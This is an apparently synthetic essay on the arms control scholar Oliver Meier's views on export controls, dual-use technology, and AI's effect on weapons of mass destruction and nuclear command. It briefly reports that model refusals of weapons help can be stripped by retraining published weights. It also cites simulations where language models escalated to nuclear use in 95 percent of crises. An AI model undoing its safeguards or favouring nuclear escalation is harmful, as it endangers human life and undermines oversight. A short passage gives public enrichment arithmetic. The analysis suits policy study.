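# Oliver Meier on Arms Control, Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Military Technologies

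## Oliver Meier's career and his understanding of arms control

Oliver Meier is a German political scientist who works on the control of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. He heads the programme on nuclear and multilateral disarmament at the European Leadership Network (ELN), a London-based think tank on European security. Most of his writing is about treaties, inspections and the spread of weapons technology. AI appears late in his work, mainly in two short ELN commentaries from June 2024 and June 2026.

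Both commentaries rest on ideas about arms control that Meier had worked out a decade earlier. He summarized them in a three-page German article, *Gibt es einen Formwandel der Rüstungskontrolle?* ("Is arms control changing its form?") (Meier 2013), one of five contributions to a forum in the journal *S+F*. He later revised and translated it as "The Changing Shape of Arms Control", a chapter in *The Future of Arms Control* by Bailes, Browne and colleagues (2014).

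### Career

Meier took his doctorate at the Free University of Berlin. The earliest post listed in the European Leadership Network's profile *Oliver Meier* is at the Verification Research, Training and Information Centre (VERTIC), which studies how to check whether states keep their treaties. He then joined the staff of Uta Zapf, a member of the German Bundestag who chaired its subcommittee on disarmament, arms control and non-proliferation. From 2005 to 2013 he was both a senior researcher at IFSH, the University of Hamburg's institute for peace and security research, and the international correspondent for the Arms Control Association, an American advocacy and research group.

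He then joined the German Institute for International and Security Affairs (SWP) in Berlin, which advises the German government and parliament, and became deputy head of its international security division. While at SWP, he and Volker Perthes called for a new security dialogue between NATO and Russia in a February 2017 Project Syndicate article, to lower the risk of conflict in the Baltic region. He later returned to IFSH, and by September 2023 he was at the ELN. His first position there was Policy and Research Director, which is still his title on an older ELN page.

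The Wilson Center's *Interview with Oliver Meier* (2022) is an oral history of his career and his views on nuclear policy. The archive's summary of it was written by a language model and reviewed by a staff member, so the summary is weak evidence for precise claims. According to that summary, he wants civil society to press for the abolition of nuclear weapons while governments take practical steps to reduce the risk.

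### The basic terms

Arms control means agreed or self-imposed limits on weapons, their development or their use, meant to reduce the risk or the harm of war. For example, the United States and Russia concluded New START in April 2010, and it expired in February 2026. Each side accepted a ceiling of 1,550 strategic warheads, but the two remained adversaries with large arsenals. Disarmament is narrower and means reducing or removing weapons. Arms control need not lead to disarmament. Erhard Forndran, a political scientist who wrote in the same forum as Meier, pointed out that measures for stability can also result in more weapons, or in different ones.

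Non-proliferation covers efforts to stop weapons, or the means to make them, from spreading. Mark Hibbs explains in the volume by Bailes and colleagues that, under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), a state may supply nuclear items to a country without nuclear weapons only if international safeguards apply. A country that buys fuel for a power reactor must therefore let inspectors check what happens to the fuel.

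Humanitarian arms control seeks to ban or limit weapons because of the harm they do to people. The Ottawa Treaty of 1997 prohibits anti-personnel landmines for this reason, regardless of their military value.

Crisis stability means that no side in a crisis has a strong reason to strike first. Forndran recalled that the first generation of nuclear weapons could do great damage but was unlikely to survive an attack. A government with such weapons has a reason to fire them before it loses them, and its opponent knows that. Submarines are hard to find, so a government with missiles on them can still retaliate after a first strike and is under much less pressure to fire early.

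### What was changing

In Meier's account, people had since the 1960s understood arms control mainly as treaties that cap existing military forces, negotiated by governments in two opposed blocs. By 2013 that model was doing badly. Russia had suspended its participation in the treaty on conventional forces in Europe. The nuclear test ban treaty had still not entered into force 17 years after it opened for signature, and the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva had been deadlocked since 1996. But Meier also noted that New START was in place, that most European armies stayed under the old conventional ceilings without any legal duty, and that states had agreed new treaties on landmines, cluster munitions and the arms trade.

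Meier widened the concept of arms control to cover both lists. He defined it as every form of cooperative control over militarily relevant technologies, capabilities and capacities, including control exercised by people outside government. He distinguished three kinds, each with its own problems: classical arms control, which seeks stability by regulating military forces; non-proliferation regimes; and humanitarian arms control.

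Classical arms control depends on a rough military balance, because each side has to give up something comparable, and Meier thought American superiority had destroyed that balance. The United States accounted for about 40 percent of world military spending in 2011. Between 2000 and 2009, NATO's European members outspent Russia by seven to one, and with the United States included the ratio was 19 to one. Meier saw little room for a symmetrical bargain on missile defences and long-range precision weapons because the American lead was so large. Russia compensated by playing up its tactical nuclear weapons, and China by investing in cyber warfare. He saw better prospects for the classical approach in South Asia and the Middle East, where states still see security mostly in terms of military strength, though both regions have too many rival powers to simply copy the European treaties.

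The problem for non-proliferation was globalisation. More than 5,000 modern chemical plants, most of them in emerging economies of the global South, could switch between products, and this flexibility also made them suitable for misuse. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention still concentrated on plants that handled chemicals on the treaty's lists. Countries such as China and India were wary of extra inspections and had little wish to change this focus.

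Meier saw humanitarian arms control as the success story. Campaigners had shifted the debate from military balance to human suffering, and willing governments had gone ahead without consensus, despite opposition from China, Russia and the United States. He added that the new norms in practice also bind states that have not joined the treaties, and cited the wide condemnation of Israel for using cluster munitions in Lebanon in 2006. This example is weaker than he suggests, because the cluster munitions treaty dates from 2008 and cannot have caused the condemnation. At most, the condemnation suggests that a norm was already forming.

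### Coercion and cooperation

The word "cooperative" is important in his definition, and its history goes back to the years after the Iraq war. In *Non-integrative arms control* (2008), Meier examined new instruments, most of them American in origin. He called them "non-integrative" because a few states set the rules, avoid binding obligations and permanent institutions, look only at proliferation, and rely more on pressure than inducement. By contrast, the NPT and similar treaties aim to include all states, treat members as equals (at least in principle) and link non-proliferation to disarmament and cooperation.

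Supporters claimed that the new instruments were quicker to create and that states complied with them better. Meier agreed that they were quicker. President George W. Bush launched the Proliferation Security Initiative, a loose partnership for stopping suspicious shipments, in May 2003, less than six months after Spanish warships found Scud missiles aboard a freighter bound for Yemen. Meier was less impressed by the initiative's record. Its best-known success was the October 2003 interception of the *BBC China*, which was carrying uranium centrifuges to Libya, but key officials later admitted that this had been part of a longer operation against the smuggling network of the Pakistani nuclear scientist A.Q. Khan.

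His other main case was UN Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004, which obliges all states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from non-state groups. The Council adopted it under the chapter of the UN Charter that permits coercive measures, but only 51 states delivered their national reports within the six-month deadline, and about three quarters had done so by the end of 2006. Other regimes had done about as well without a threat of coercion. Meier concluded that the threat had made no noticeable difference, because most failures came from lack of capacity, neglect or bureaucratic ignorance, and he recommended assistance instead. His reasoning seems plausible, though filing a report is a poor measure of whether a state controls its laboratories and ports. He also credited the resolution with reaching countries that had stayed outside the treaties.

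*Arms Control in the 21st Century: Between Coercion and Cooperation*, edited by Meier and Daase (2013), examined whether coercion was displacing agreement as the basis of arms control. Meier contributed the chapter on "Non-Cooperative Arms Control". Some contributors saw such a shift, and Sabine Jaberg, who introduced the *S+F* forum, noted the awkward result that, on that view, the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 would count as arms control.

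In the forum, Meier did not count coercion as arms control. He accepted that it could help enforce rules states had already agreed to, provided it was lawful, proportionate and effective, but argued that arms control depends in the long run on voluntary, reciprocal and inclusive obligations. This is a fairly standard position. A chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of Modern Diplomacy* also leaves out the Proliferation Security Initiative, on the grounds that its members police others and accept no mutual limits. The textbook chapter *Does Arms Control Have a Future?* likewise presents coercive disarmament as an exception to the rule that arms control is cooperative.

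Syria soon provided a hard case for judging how much coercion achieves. In the German article, Meier called Syria's 2012 threat to use chemical weapons against foreign intervention an own goal, and saw it as a sign that such weapons had little strategic value left. After the massive chemical attack of August 2013, he dropped that argument from the English version and wrote that it was too early to judge the consequences. He added that the Assad government had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention under international pressure and opened its arsenal to inspectors. This fits his view that coercion can support agreed rules without replacing them, though it is difficult to call Syria's accession voluntary in any strong sense.

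### Change or decline?

An obvious objection is that Meier described a decline and called it a change. By 2022 pessimism about arms control was common. *Not one without the other* (2022), a policy brief from the Dutch think tank HCSS, remarked that people often frame "arms control and its demise" as a matter for Washington, Moscow and increasingly Beijing. New START, the first item on Meier's list of hopeful signs, was by early 2023 the last remaining arms control pact between the United States and Russia. In February of that year President Putin announced that Russia would suspend its participation, according to the introduction to an interview with Roberts (2023) in *China's Emergence as a Second Nuclear Peer*.

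Meier's wide definition makes the thesis hard to refute, since any new treaty on any weapon can count as a new form of arms control. But a ban on landmines does nothing to limit nuclear missiles. The objection looks right about restraint among the great powers. His case is stronger for rule-making in general, where campaigners and smaller states did achieve things that the old model did not allow for. Both points fit the view Alyson Bailes gave in her chapter of the volume by Bailes and colleagues, that evolution means adaptation to circumstances and can bring regression as easily as progress.

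Meier's explanation has held up less well than his description. If American dominance had been the main obstacle, the growth of a rival should have made bargaining easier. But when Roberts spoke, China was rapidly expanding its nuclear forces, the United States faced two nuclear-armed major adversaries for the first time, and the last treaty was still failing. The war in Ukraine complicates this test, but the result favours the explanation that the physicist Götz Neuneck gave in the 2013 forum, that the leading powers lacked the political will. Gallagher (2019), in *Re-thinking the Unthinkable*, blamed the theory itself, arguing that the habit of treating arms control as a largely technical way to stabilise deterrence had become a hindrance. Meier kept stability as the purpose of the classical branch, but he too set a political condition, that the strongest states must come to see restraint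 in advanced weapons as in their enlightened self-interest, though he did not explain how they could be persuaded.

### Future military technologies

That condition matters most for new weapons. Meier named missile defences, cyber technology and armed drones as fields that were not yet regulated. He also worried that governments might use force more readily if more precise weapons caused less unintended damage. He expected new information technology to help inspectors, who could combine many sources of evidence about whether a state was keeping its commitments. Neither the German nor the English text mentions AI.

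Others in the forum explained why new technology is a persistent problem for arms control. The peace researcher Dieter Senghaas cited the American-Soviet agreements of 1972, which capped the number of missile launchers but deliberately left out multiple warheads. Both sides then put more warheads on each permitted missile, at first three and later as many as sixteen. The physicist Jürgen Altmann was more hopeful. He wrote that arms control has nearly always lagged behind military technology, but that it has mostly worked where states agreed on it. They needed a reliable way to detect violations in time. Satellites provided one for strategic missiles and bombers from the 1960s, and on-site inspections followed under Gorbachev.

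Newer weapons make that condition harder to meet. Nikolai Sokov, a contributor to the volume by Bailes and colleagues, observed that guided conventional weapons are small and can have the same dimensions as unguided ones, so inspectors cannot simply count them. He proposed replacing numerical limits with notifications of movements and exchanges of data. Meier similarly advised that a binding, verifiable treaty is not always the most promising model. In the English version, he also extended the scope of arms control norms to include research and singled out "novel types of destabilizing weapons".

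He returned to the subject on 20 September 2023 in a keynote at the Science · Peace · Security ’23 conference. The talk was titled "The politics of emerging and destructive technologies" (*Program for Wednesday, September 20th*), a variation on the usual phrase "emerging and disruptive technologies". According to the abstract, many governments use and misuse such technologies to gain military and strategic advantages. To find political openings for reducing the risks, the abstract says, critical analysis is needed of the structures, actors and motivations behind "qualitative arms dynamics", the race for better rather than more weapons. Meier planned to concentrate on Germany, with examples from military innovation in areas related to nuclear weapons, and to show where scientists and others could influence decisions early enough to prepare for arms control.

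## Dual-use technology and the limits of export controls

Most of what a state needs to build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons also has ordinary civilian uses. Governments deal with this mainly through export controls, which require companies to get a licence before they send certain goods or information abroad. Meier wanted to know both whether these controls stop anyone and whether other states accept them.

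### What makes a technology dual-use

In *Technology Transfers and Non-Proliferation*, a volume he edited, Meier (2014) used "dual-use" for information, materials and equipment that people can easily apply to peaceful or hostile ends. The distinction between peaceful and hostile differs from the one between civilian and military. An army laboratory that develops an anthrax vaccine is military, but its purpose is protective and the Biological Weapons Convention allows the work. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo was a civilian organisation, but it released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995.

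The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for power reactors or for weapons, so the equipment alone does not reveal its purpose. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need around 4 percent, and weapons usually need around 90 percent. Centrifuges spin uranium gas so that uranium-235, the lighter isotope, collects near the centre. Operators pass the gas through many machines in sequence, raising the share of uranium-235 a little each time.

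Engineers measure the effort in separative work units. If the operator leaves 0.3 percent uranium-235 in the waste, a kilogram of 4 percent fuel takes about 5 units and a kilogram of weapons-grade uranium about 193. That looks like a wide gap, but an operator who starts from reactor fuel already has about two thirds of the work behind him. A plant that makes 20 tonnes of fuel a year, roughly what one large reactor needs, could instead make enough weapons-grade uranium for about 20 bombs. (This counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 per bomb, the quantity that international inspectors use as their yardstick.)

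An inspector has to look beyond the centrifuge to the enrichment level, the piping between the machines, the size of the plant compared with the reactors it supplies, and whether the owner declared the plant. Chemicals pose the same difficulty. Chlorine purifies drinking water and was also the first toxic chemical that armies used on a large scale in the First World War.

Governments do not always examine these questions closely, even at home. American regulators took three years to license a plant for Silex, a process that enriches uranium with lasers. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, of the organisations that knew the process in detail, only the applicant, GE Hitachi, had tried to analyse the proliferation risk. Its assessment was reportedly seven pages long, including three pages of author biographies.

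### Control and cooperation

The German Foundation for Peace Research funded Meier's project on the subject at IFSH. IFSH's *Seminar on dual-use technology transfers* describes a project conference in Berlin, where thirty academics and practitioners discussed how to improve controls on sensitive technologies "without unduly hampering their peaceful application". Meier and Hunger (2014) wrote *Between Control and Cooperation*, the report for the foundation. Iris Hunger specialised in biological weapons and also contributed to the Routledge volume.

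The threat of terrorist attacks with weapons of mass destruction makes it necessary to keep dual-use technology away from people who would misuse it, but states that have given up such weapons have a treaty claim to the technology for peaceful use. The NPT recognises their right to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. The Biological Weapons Convention gives its members the right to take part in the fullest possible exchange of equipment and information. The EU Non-Proliferation Consortium also quotes a clause requiring members to carry out the convention in a way that avoids hampering one another's economic or technological development. A buyer may therefore see aRefusal to sell as a broken promise, even when the government refusing believes it is preventing a weapon.

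Meier treated this as a problem of legitimacy, meaning whether states regard the rules as fair enough to follow without compulsion. Legitimacy matters in practice because refusing a sale achieves little if the buyer can go elsewhere. The Carnegie Endowment (2013) estimated that perhaps 150 countries were producing goods that could be described as dual-use nuclear items, which is too many for a small group of suppliers to police without help.

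Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an informal body that agrees guidelines for nuclear exports, counter that clear conditions make trade more predictable and so enable peaceful cooperation, as SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, explains. This argument is convincing for buyers who can meet the conditions, but less so for states that had no part in writing them. In negotiations on strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention, governments broadly agreed that export controls helped curb proliferation, but some called them discriminatory, especially the controls set by the Australia Group, another informal group of suppliers. The talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft, not because of this resentment.

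India is the hardest case, and Meier gave it its own chapter in the volume. Governments formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group because India tested a nuclear explosive in 1974 with the help of technology from Canada and the United States. In 2008 the group's 46 governments exempted India from the rule that a buyer must accept international safeguards on all its nuclear activities. Goldschmidt (2011) argued in *NSG Membership* that this undermined the credibility of the whole regime, since India had never joined the NPT. *The Non-Proliferation Orthodoxies Stalling India's NSG Bid*, published by IDSA, a New Delhi defence institute, argues that the exemption turned India from a "proliferation problem" into part of the solution, and adds that some critics of the exemption later signed nuclear agreements with India themselves. This argument may well answer the fear that India would spread weapons,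 but it does not answer the complaint about unequal treatment, which is the one that matters for legitimacy. India got nuclear trade without the full inspections that non-nuclear-weapon states had accepted in return for it.

Meier proposed a better balance between control and cooperation, and his volume covers both. Andreas Persbo and Angela Woodward wrote on improving multilateral controls through detection, deterrence and confidence-building. Jo Husbands treated cooperation on biosecurity as part of a strategy against misuse, and Louis-Victor Bril described the EU's regional centres for reducing chemical, biological and nuclear risks. The logic is that a country that gets help securing its laboratories has more reason to accept controls. This also fits Meier's 2008 advice to help states meet Resolution 1540 rather than threaten them.

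The balance carries a risk because cooperation can itself supply the means for a weapon, as India's 1974 test showed. It is also difficult to strike within a single bloc. Meier's *The Role of the EU in Controlling Sensitive Nuclear Technologies* examines the European Union, whose members include a nuclear-armed state, countries with enrichment plants and countries that reject nuclear power altogether. The Friedensgutachten (2026), an annual report by German peace researchers that IFSH publishes with other institutes, similarly calls for cooperative regulation that strikes a new balance between free research, economic dynamism and international security.

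### A ban that depends on purpose

Export controls mostly work from lists of items, while the treaties banning chemical and biological weapons start from a broader rule, the general purpose criterion. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, toxic chemicals and their precursors are weapons unless they are intended for a permitted purpose and their type and quantity fit that purpose. Chlorine is therefore legal at a waterworks but is a chemical weapon in an artillery shell. The Biological Weapons Convention has a similar rule for microbes and toxins, "whatever their origin or method of production".

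In the European Leadership Network's *The fast and the deadly* (2024), Meier concluded that the criterion applies "whether AI comes into play or not". This seems clearly right for new molecules. If a chemist uses a model to design an unlisted nerve agent and then makes it to kill people, any amount of it is a chemical weapon, because the ban doesn't depend on the list. The Novichok nerve agents are a precedent. Attackers used one in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. The treaty's members did not agree to add the Novichoks to its list until November 2019, but the attack still violated the treaty.

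The Chemical Weapons Convention's list of chemicals determines what countries must declare and where inspectors routinely go, so a new agent can be illegal and still escape detection. Biological weapons are even harder to detect, because the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors and outsiders have often misjudged what a country was doing. *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* cites a study of 44 countries suspected of pursuing biological weapons since 1915, 18 of which probably never had a programme.

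*The INTENT Framework* (2025), by the American non-profit NTI, proposes four indicators to make purpose easier to judge: technical risk, executive oversight, negligence and transparency. Assessors would ask, for example, whether a laboratory can justify its dangerous agents and whether it vets its staff. They would probably catch careless laboratories more often than hostile ones this way, since a secret weapons programme also has good reason to vet its staff well.

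The criterion also applies to agents and not to software. A model that proposes toxic molecules is not a chemical weapon, although the Chemical Weapons Convention separately forbids its members from assisting anyone in a banned activity. Meier accepted that AI may test the prohibitions, for instance by merging chemistry and biotechnology with other new technologies. He wanted the organisation that oversees the convention to monitor this closely.

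### Does AI escape export controls?

Meier was much less confident about controlling the supply of the technology. He wrote in 2024 that AI is itself a proliferation concern because "as an intangible technology, it spreads easily" and supply-side controls can hardly contain it. His argument treats AI as a single thing, but an AI system needs know-how, a trained model and a great deal of hardware, and governments can control some of these much more easily than others.

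Know-how is the hardest thing to control, and this was already true of nuclear technology. In the 1970s A.Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan. SIPRI (2025), in a paper on research security, notes that EU export controls also cover transfers by intangible means, so an engineer who emails a controlled design abroad may need a licence. But customs officers don't see such emails, and in 2013 the Carnegie Endowment found no comprehensive multilateral understandings for controlling nuclear technology transferred by computer. Khan's later customers still needed machines, however, such as the centrifuges aboard the ship *BBC China*.

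A trained model consists of weights, the numbers that training produces. A trillion weights stored at one byte each fill one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Meier's claim holds up well here, because once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can copy them and nobody can recall them.

It holds up less well for models that a company runs on its own servers and sells as a service. On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. GMF's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* describes the order as an unpublished export control directive from the Commerce Department. It came within days of Fable 5's public release, while Mythos 5 was available only to selected companies and agencies. According to the consultancy APCO's *AI Access as a Geopolitical Risk* (2026), Anthropic could not reliably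 tell American users from foreign ones, so it restricted access worldwide.

A government had thus controlled an intangible technology with one letter to one supplier. This was possible because, as Meier noted in his commentary, a few big companies dominated the market, which made regulation easier. But the order also affected Americans it was not aimed at, and it could not restrict models whose weights were already public.

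Chips and data centres are as physical as centrifuges. Meier's commentary mentions neither, so applying his older ideas to them is an inference. According to *Tech War 2.0* (2025), from the EU Institute for Security Studies (EUISS), by the time President Biden left office the United States had blocked shipments to China of advanced memory chips, chipmaking machines and AI processors such as Nvidia's A100. Manufacturers make roughly 90 percent of the world's semiconductors with machines from one Dutch company, ASML, a more concentrated supply than nuclear technology ever had.

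Even so, Washington could not use it alone. CERRE's *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (2026) describes how the United States pressed the Netherlands to stop exporting high-end lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, despite ASML's opposition. Washington then sought controls on components too, which would have affected the German firms Zeiss, Trumpf and BASF. Chorzempa and von Daniels argued in SWP's *New US Export Controls* (2023) that unilateral controls would not deny China dual-use technology.

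Companies can get around even a control that all the suppliers support. A company that cannot import advanced chips may still rent time on them over the internet from a data centre in another country, and a rule about shipping hardware does not by itself prevent that. This supports Meier's view. But governments can identify and regulate the companies that own data centres, and a country that can get neither the chips nor the machines to make them has to build its own industry. CERRE mentions growing fears that China would do so in lithography. Hardware controls are therefore more likely to delay a competitor than to stop it.

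This kind of delay matters mainly between states that compete to train the best models. It offers little protection against a small group that wants advice on making a toxin, because running a finished model takes far less hardware than training one. Meier was worried about such groups, and his claim looks mostly correct for them, but it is too broad as a statement about AI in general.

His older concern with legitimacy raises a further problem for chip controls. A country without nuclear weapons can qualify for nuclear trade by accepting safeguards. No treaty sets out what a Chinese company could do to qualify for the most advanced chips, and Biden's national security adviser openly wanted to keep "as large a lead as possible" in foundational technologies. A supplier with a near-monopoly does not need the buyer's consent, but the United States does need the consent of other suppliers, and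 it is losing some of their goodwill. After the June order, the Robert Schuman Foundation's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) called the measure ineffective and asked for international consultation. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) reported that politicians from France's Gabriel Attal to the Netherlands' Geert Wilders were calling for AI sovereignty. If Europe builds its own advanced models, American controls on access will have less effect there.

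## How AI could make weapons of mass destruction more dangerous

Meier made his fullest argument about AI in "The fast and the deadly", a commentary that the European Leadership Network published on 27 June 2024, the day before a German Foreign Office conference on the subject. He argued that AI speeds up the development of weapons of mass destruction, helps people who could not have built them before to get them, and lowers the threshold for using them. He therefore concluded that governments should slow AI's entry into the weapons field without trying to slow AI itself.

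### Faster development

Meier wrote that AI could help engineers optimise uranium enrichment and plutonium separation for nuclear weapons, but that this work remains expensive and needs large industrial plants. He worried more about chemical weapons, and cited a warning from the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons about how quickly AI can find new ways to make known toxic compounds.

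His most striking evidence is an experiment by the biosecurity scholar Filippa Lentzos and colleagues. In less than six hours on standard hardware, their software generated 40,000 molecules that met a threshold the researchers had set. Meier concluded that the molecules were likely more toxic than publicly known chemical warfare agents, but the experiment cannot support that conclusion, because the software only predicted toxicity and the researchers did not make or test the molecules. Even if a prediction is correct, an attacker may be unable to produce the compound, keep it stable or deliver it. Attackers also already had lethal chemicals to choose from. Aum Shinrikyo used sarin, which chemists had known since the 1930s, and struggled mainly to make and spread it. The experiment matters more for inspectors who work from a list of agents, because it suggests that a small team can search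 for unlisted ones quickly and cheaply.

Bajema and Zarka (2025), in *Revolution or Evolution?*, were more cautious after a year-long study for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency. They surveyed specialists in all three kinds of weapon, held a workshop, and concluded that AI had brought evolution but not yet a revolution. They expected efficiency gains for nuclear programmes and incremental gains for chemical ones. They argue that a model can directly help only with the parts of a weapons programme that have been digitised or automated. Biotech companies already store genomes as digital files, for instance, but much practical laboratory skill is known only to the people who practise it.

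Meier's first premise therefore holds best for governments that already have laboratories and weapons programmes. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired American general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, expected AI to be highly valuable in designing warheads. He saw little risk in this use, whereas Meier wanted to slow it.

### Help for newcomers

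The second premise is that AI could advise illicit groups on how to build such weapons from scratch. Meier acknowledged that commercial providers had set their models to refuse such requests, but he did not expect the refusals to keep working. He thought the spread of the models themselves might later be the bigger problem. He was right to doubt the refusals, at least for models with published weights, since users can retrain these to answer.

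Meier overstated the nuclear risk when he wrote that AI could help people who lack the knowledge to produce fissile material acquire weapons capabilities. Even with perfect instructions, a group would still need a source of uranium, centrifuges and somewhere to hide them. Biological weapons are the more serious case because the equipment is smaller and more common. Bajema and Zarka thought AI could make some of that work more efficient, but that old hurdles, including delivery, remained. They also pointed out that a group with more capability does not automatically want to use it, and thought some warnings from technology leaders were overstated.

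Their evidence was expert opinion, since there are hardly any historical cases to study. The developers' own tests gave more reason for concern. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training to make such weapons. That is weaker evidence than showing that the model does help them, and Lentzos herself asked for a nuanced, evidence-based view in her chapter on biology in *Artificial Intelligence, Non-Proliferation and Disarmament* (Reinhold, Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues, 2025). But models have improved much since 2025, so reassuring findings from that year are less reliable now. Meier's premise seems plausible for biological weapons, weaker for chemical ones and mostly wrong for nuclear ones.

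### The threshold for nuclear use

Meier applied his third premise to all three kinds of weapon, but his examples concern nuclear command and control. This system consists of the people, sensors, communications and procedures that governments use to detect attacks and order launches. According to Shanahan, the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate parts of it.

Meier worried that AI could make governments fear a disarming strike. Crisis stability depends largely on submarines and mobile launchers staying hidden, and AI might sift sonar recordings or satellite images well enough to find them. A government that merely suspects an opponent can do this has a reason to build more weapons, or to prepare to launch as soon as its sensors indicate an attack. Launching on warning leaves leaders only minutes to decide and makes them depend on whatever system interprets the sensor data. Because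 governments reveal so little about their use of AI, Meier expected the suspicion to set off a race to the bottom.

Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, found this fear in several countries. A 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, argued for missiles on road vehicles because AI and better sensors might expose submarines. A 2018 study from Tsinghua University described Chinese and Russian worries about mobile launchers. There is less evidence that the fear has changed how countries deploy their weapons. The US government thinks China may be moving towards launch on warning, but Su and colleagues noted that nobody has yet linked AI directly to such efforts.

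Meier also worried that leaders would rely on systems with incomplete or manipulated data. He supported this with a UN finding that gender bias can enter machine learning, but past false alarms are better examples because they involved missile warning itself. In 1983 a partly automated Soviet system reported American missiles that did not exist. In November 1979 a training tape ended up in an operational American warning computer. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, argued that an AI combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have read the tape as a real attack, because a realistic tape contains the same data that sensors would report during an attack. Only someone who looked beyond the sensor data could recognise the mistake.

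A simple calculation helps explain why outside knowledge matters so much. Suppose a warning system never misses an attack and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, only about one alarm in a hundred is real. If false alarms were ten times rarer, about one alarm in eleven would be real. In a severe crisis, when the chance of an attack might be one in a thousand per day, about ten alarms in eleven would be real even with the original system. The probability that an alarm is real therefore depends heavily on the political situation, which sensors don't measure. An AI could in principle learn to take politics into account, but as Su and colleagues observed, there have been few nuclear crises for it to learn from.

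### Who uses AI, and who has promised human control

Meier wrote that all nuclear weapon states had begun to integrate AI into their command and control systems. He gave no source, and outsiders cannot easily check the claim. According to Lin, it is not publicly known how any country uses AI for any specific purpose in nuclear command. Shanahan saw no evidence in September 2025 that any nuclear state even intended to put AI directly into these systems. This is hard to reconcile with what General Anthony Cotton, then commander of US nuclear forces, told the Senate in March 2025. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, quotes him as saying that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making" and saw opportunities to adopt it in the nuclear systems architecture.

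Part of the disagreement is about what counts as command and control. Waslekar (2025), in *A nuclear war started by AI sounds like sci-fiction. It isn’t*, wrote that the five big nuclear powers use AI to detect threats and select targets, but none says it has AI in its launch command systems. Meier may well have been right if command and control includes sensors and intelligence, but there was no public evidence for his claim if the term covers only the chain that carries a launch order. By September 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* described AI as already being integrated into nuclear systems.

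He also wrote of a consensus among nuclear weapon states that a human must stay in the loop. This was premature in June 2024, when Britain, France and the United States had publicly committed to it but China and Russia had not. The table draws on Su and colleagues and on Lin.

| State | Public position by June 2024 | Later steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decision (2022) | Endorsed a summit blueprint on military AI (September 2024); joint position with China (November 2024) |
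| United Kingdom | Human political control of nuclear weapons at all times (2022) | Endorsed the blueprint |
| France | Human control and involvement, in a joint paper with Britain and the United States (2022) | Endorsed the blueprint |
| China | No comparable commitment | Joint position with the United States (November 2024) |
| Pakistan | No comparable commitment | Endorsed the blueprint |
| Russia, India, Israel, North Korea | No clear official position | No clear official position by October 2025 |

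The most important change came on 16 November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. After that meeting, four of the five nuclear weapon states had taken a public position on the issue. Russia had not, though a month later the commander of its missile forces said that replacing humans in this decision was "currently impractical", which does not rule it out later.

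In December 2025, the UN General Assembly demanded that countries maintain human control and oversight over nuclear command systems, including those with AI. The United Nations recorded 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. Britain, France and the United States voted against the resolution, although they had already promised something close to what it demanded. Russia, Israel and North Korea also voted against it, and RSIS (2026), a Singapore institute, reported that every nuclear weapon state either opposed it or abstained. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* connects the American vote with Washington's wider resistance to international rules on AI. The British, French and American promises still stand, but the votes suggest that these governments want to decide for themselves what the promises mean.

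The meaning of human control does vary. A human "in the loop" usually has to approve an action before the machine takes it, while a human "on the loop" supervises and can step in. The American commitment covers actions that inform the president's decision, while the Lima statement mentions only the decision itself. Lin imagined a fully automated chain that turns satellite and radar data into a confident recommendation to the national leader. The leader would still be in the loop but would have no independent information, and people tend to trust a computer's conclusions too readily. Meier's warning that states may understand human control differently has proved more accurate than his claim of a consensus.

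Su and colleagues report that officials from countries without nuclear weapons also objected to the principle of human control itself, fearing it might legitimise human decisions to use these weapons. A sentence on human control of nuclear weapons was therefore left out of the 2023 American-led political declaration on military AI. Meier cited that declaration as confirming principles that also apply to weapons of mass destruction, but as Shanahan pointed out, its final text does not mention nuclear weapons.

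### The case that AI will not start a nuclear war

In AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), the defence analyst Peter W. Singer argued that researchers have concentrated on the wrong danger. He cited a King's College London study in which language models turned to nuclear weapons in 95 percent of simulated crises. The result seems to support Meier's warning that military AI would lean towards fighting, but Singer argued that no government would let a model make nuclear decisions. He said elected leaders would not hand over the most important decision of their lives, and authoritarian leaders are even less inclined to share power. He also cited a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which sought AI for nuclear decisions. Nuclear weapons are mostly meant for large targets that planners have chosen in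 advance, so armed forces need AI less for nuclear strikes than for a fast conventional campaign.

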